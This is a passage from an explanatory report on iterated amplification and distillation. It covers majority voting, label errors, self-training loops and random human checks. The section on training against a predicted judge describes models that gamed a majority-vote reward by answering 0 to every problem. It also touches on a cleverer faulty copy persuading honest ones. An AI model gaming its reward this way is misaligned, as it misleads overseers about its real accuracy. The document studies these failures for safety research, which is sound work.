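The chance that two of the three copies fail is about 3ε², or 0.12% when ε is 2%, and the procedure then has little chance of succeeding. A single failure is much more common, at about 6%. Choosing a proposal at random would then pick the bad one a third of the time, which brings the error rate back to about 2%. The procedure therefore helps only if the two good copies can recognise a good proposal more often than chance.

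It also needs failures to be rare on every question, not just on average. If the model fails 60% of the time on a particular question, a majority vote of three fails about 65% of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a different problem, one that calls for making them harder to find.

Voting is harder to use for judgments than for sums, because a judgment may have many good answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the model picks among the hundred at random. If the copies of the model that choose good answers can't agree on one, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. Agreement is even harder on long tasks, because the copies need a shared plan. If they adopt one copy's first move without understanding the plan behind it, they depend on that copy for the rest of the task.

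The three copies also have to be about equally able. Two honest copies could probably outvote an equally clever bad one, but a much cleverer one might persuade them. The discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent on the question, so making the system more reliable reduces its capability somewhat. Christiano hoped that amplification would add capability faster than this step removes it, and considered that plausible but far from certain.

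### A faulty overseer

Richard Möhn wanted to find out whether IDA needs this extra step. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to adapt the code from Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail on purpose and measure how often the trained model failed. Christiano funded the work.

Möhn started with a tiny model on an easy version of the shuffling puzzle, using the original kind of training. The model became more reliable than its overseer, the team of H' and copies of X that produced its labels. This contradicts the assumption that a predictor copies every mistake in its labels, and suggests that distillation can remove some errors by itself.

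Möhn warned that the experiment gave few other insights, since the remaining results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes in the set-up. Möhn left AI alignment research in 2020 after reporting only these first experiments, which don't show whether the effect survives on harder tasks or over many rounds of larger training runs.

### Why some wrong labels do no harm

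*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how a model can learn from labels that are often wrong. The study used reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model answered each problem 16 times, and training rewarded the answers that matched the label, which was either the correct answer or the model's own most common answer.

Each training step adds up the weight changes computed from a batch of problems, here 256, and applies the total. Each problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless many other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction. In one batch, the model's most common answer was wrong on 76 problems, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

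They then corrupted the correct labels in two ways. One method reversed the rewards of randomly chosen responses. The other always chose the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so the errors followed a rule. They compared the resulting updates with the update from correct labels, using a measure that is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they partly oppose each other:

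| Share of rewards reversed | Random errors | Errors that follow a rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. If training reverses each reward at random with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one, so a 20% error rate shrinks the update to 60% of its correct size without changing its direction. If the same number of errors are chosen by length instead, the model mostly learns something else.

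The labels from the model's own majority vote behaved like labels with random errors, which is encouraging for IDA. But after 20 steps, training on correct labels still worked clearly better. The model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of test problems before training, 77.2% after training on its own labels and 84.5% after training on correct ones. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from different steps pointed very slightly in the same direction and so accumulated a little faster than random ones, but they haven't shown that this explains the gap.

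The harm from wrong labels also depends on how a model trains on them. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) had a small model write its own questions and answers. In ordinary training, the model learned to produce those answers. In their method, a teacher copy of the model saw the answer as a hint, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's own response. When they replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, the ordinarily trained model's score on a broad set of exam questions fell by 5.7 points, leaving it worse than before training. With the new method, the score fell by 1.9 points but was still 3.3 points higher than before training. The teacher can apparently rely on its own knowledge when the hint is wrong.

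Outside that test, Sick and colleagues also filtered the questions by requiring the model to reach the same answer again without seeing the first one, and once more after rewording the question. This improved the results, but it tests only consistency, so a mistake that the model makes every time passes both checks.

### Many rounds on a model's own labels

The longest of these experiments ran for 15 rounds. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one part of the system invented maths problems and another solved them, using its most common answer as the label. Then both trained on the results. The researchers tested the solver on 500 separate problems:

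| Round | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4 and then fell by a third. The solver also used fewer and fewer methods, so its attempts became more alike. This is particularly bad for a system that relies on voting, because similar attempts are more likely to share mistakes.

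Wang and colleagues saw the same rise, plateau and decline in all six methods they tested. To predict the decline, they trained a very small language model on each round's data and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's data. In every method, this measure of new information had fallen nearly to zero one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once the measure had stayed low for two rounds raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. Always stopping at the best round would have added less than a point.

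Shorter experiments have had more mixed results. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions for five rounds. With two established methods, the model improved and then declined, possibly because it trained too much on questions it already found easy. With a version that collected more of the hard questions, it kept improving, but by less each round. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model that answers questions about satellite images improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds, by which point it had nearly levelled off. It kept improving when the researchers doubled the pool of training questions each round, so the levelling off came mostly from a lack of new questions.

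The amount of training between rounds also matters. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) had a model label recordings for emotion and for which words the speaker stressed. With 10 passes through the data before each relabelling, the labels stayed fairly accurate. With 50 passes, the score for stressed words in one setting fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 (1 is perfect), apparently because the model had time to learn its own labelling mistakes.

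These loops are a harsher test than IDA in one respect. Most of them improve the labels only by voting or filtering, while IDA's labels come from a team that can solve harder problems than the model alone. Each round of IDA can therefore add something new, and the 2018 puzzle experiments stayed stable. But those experiments used a program that always split the puzzles up correctly. A human expert who repeatedly leaves out the same consideration would introduce an error that training doesn't average out.

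### When the questions change

A 2% error rate in one round is a poor guide to the error rate in the next if the questions get harder. Two studies of labels that models generated themselves got opposite results, apparently for this reason. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model labelled the same maths problems repeatedly, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. In *AERO* (2026), the model labelled harder problems each round, and its labels became less accurate. By the fifth round, only 35% of the labels chosen by majority vote were right. A method that made the model reconsider its answers was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy also fell.

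IDA is designed to move on to harder questions. Its questions also come from H', which has learned to imitate a person and may generate questions that no person would ask. In the simple model above, voting nearly eliminates errors when the predictor's error rate is 2%, but errors grow despite the vote if the rate rises to 10% on these new questions.

The change can be hard to notice because a predictor's confidence is also least reliable on unfamiliar questions. If the predictor wrongly classifies a question as easy, the label for that question would go straight into the next round of distillation.

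### Training a model to please a predicted judge

The errors described so far are accidental. Such errors become much more dangerous when a model is trained to get high scores from a predicted judge, because training rewards it for finding the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a predicted judge wrongly approves one bad answer in 1,000. A single bad answer will almost certainly be rejected. But if a model can try 1,000 different bad answers, and the judge's mistakes on them are independent, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the judge approves. Reinforcement learning is somewhat similar, because it tries many responses and makes the ones that score well more likely, whatever the reason for the score.

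In May 2025, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues measured this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using a model whose rewards depended on its own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each maths problem 32 times, and an answer earned a reward if it matched the most common one. For the first few hundred steps, the model improved about as fast as one trained on correct answers. When it was trained on the hardest set of problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward suddenly rose.

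The model had learned an easier way to make its answers agree, which was to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. The reward does not penalize this, since the answers of a model that always outputs 0 agree perfectly.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that behaviour. In one example, a model had to work out how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it found the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers received the full reward because all the other attempts had also ended in 0.

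A separate judge is harder to exploit than a majority vote, but the danger is similar. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) used a weaker language model as the judge, reward also kept rising while accuracy fell, and adding a critic delayed the problem. Wilson and colleagues used a reward model to judge a model that hadn't started training. The reward model pushed the weights in almost the same direction as the correct answers did (0.98 on their measure), but its errors strongly resembled one another. A judge can therefore look nearly perfect at first and still make similar errors that a model can exploit later.

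Shafayat and colleagues found that they could delay the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems, or by taking all the labels from the original model so that the model in training couldn't influence them. Fixing the labels this way worked about as well as updating them and was much more stable. But in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, labels from the original model gave much less of the useful update than fresh ones, even though they were nearly as accurate. IDA can't rely on fixed labels for long in any case, because the model has to help answer harder questions than its predecessor could.

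### Checking a random 1%

Running the slow process on a random 1% of questions, as in Christiano's considered judgment proposal, can reveal mistakes the predictor makes with confidence.

Random checks find common failures quickly but rare ones slowly. If the predictor fails on 0.1% of questions, the chance that n random checks include at least one failure is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Chance of finding at least one failure | Checks needed | Predictions made by then, if 1% are checked |
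|---|---|---|
| 50% | 693 | 69,300 |
| 95% | 2,995 | 299,500 |
| 99% | 4,603 | 460,300 |

By the time the chance reaches 95%, the predictor has made about 300 mistakes. At five hours each, the 2,995 checks would take about 15,000 hours, or seven and a half years of full-time work for one person. A large platform might be able to afford that, but repeating it after every round of distillation would be a lot of work.

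A much smaller sample is enough to notice a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their 17,398 training problems, along with the correct answers, and found that accuracy on these roughly 174 problems was a good guide to when to stop training. A failure that affects one problem in 1,000 would have only a 16% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

Random checks do little to improve the labels directly. If 9.6% of the labels are wrong and a person checks a random 1% of all the labels and corrects any errors, about 9.5% are still wrong. Most of the benefit has to come from what people do after finding a failure, such as stopping training or looking for similar cases.

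The checks also can't be more accurate than the slow process. In Christiano's proposal, the person doing a check can consult the predictor. If the predictor gives the wrong state budget every time, the person may use the same wrong figure, and the check will confirm the mistake. People therefore need to do some checks without the predictor, which makes those checks even slower.

### Amplification when the model is in use

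A system can answer each question by running the whole team instead of using the distilled model's immediate answer. This avoids any errors that distillation introduces. If the team gets 9.6% of answers wrong and distillation adds 2 percentage points, running the team lowers the error rate from 11.6% to 9.6%.

The larger benefit comes from spending more computation on each answer. If errors are independent, voting on all five subquestions reduces the error rate to 0.6% and takes fifteen calls. Splitting each subquestion into five more and voting at both levels lets the team answer questions one level harder with an error rate of about 0.05%, but takes 225 calls. The game-playing programs similarly benefit from more computation, as their networks are much stronger with search than without it.

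More computation doesn't correct errors that every call shares. It also defeats part of the purpose of distillation, so it makes most sense when the question is important or the fast answer is doubtful.

### Correcting labels against outside facts

Outside facts can reveal shared errors because they are independent of the model. When Wang and colleagues added outside data after their loop had stopped producing anything new, average accuracy on seven maths tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. Examples similar to the problems the model was getting wrong helped most.

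In the five-subquestion example, small error rates grow almost fivefold each round, so someone would have to find and fix about four-fifths of the wrong labels every round to stop errors from growing. Starting from a 2% error rate, 9.6% of the new labels would be wrong, and fixing four-fifths of them would reduce that to 1.9%.

Checking the subquestions may be easier than checking the final labels. In the Romney example, a program could compare the predictor's answers about budgets, staff numbers and inflation with official statistics. But those statistics don't determine whether a smaller budget with more employees counts as a cut. If the predictor always answers that question as one editor would, the bias passes into every later round, and only other people's judgment can reveal it.
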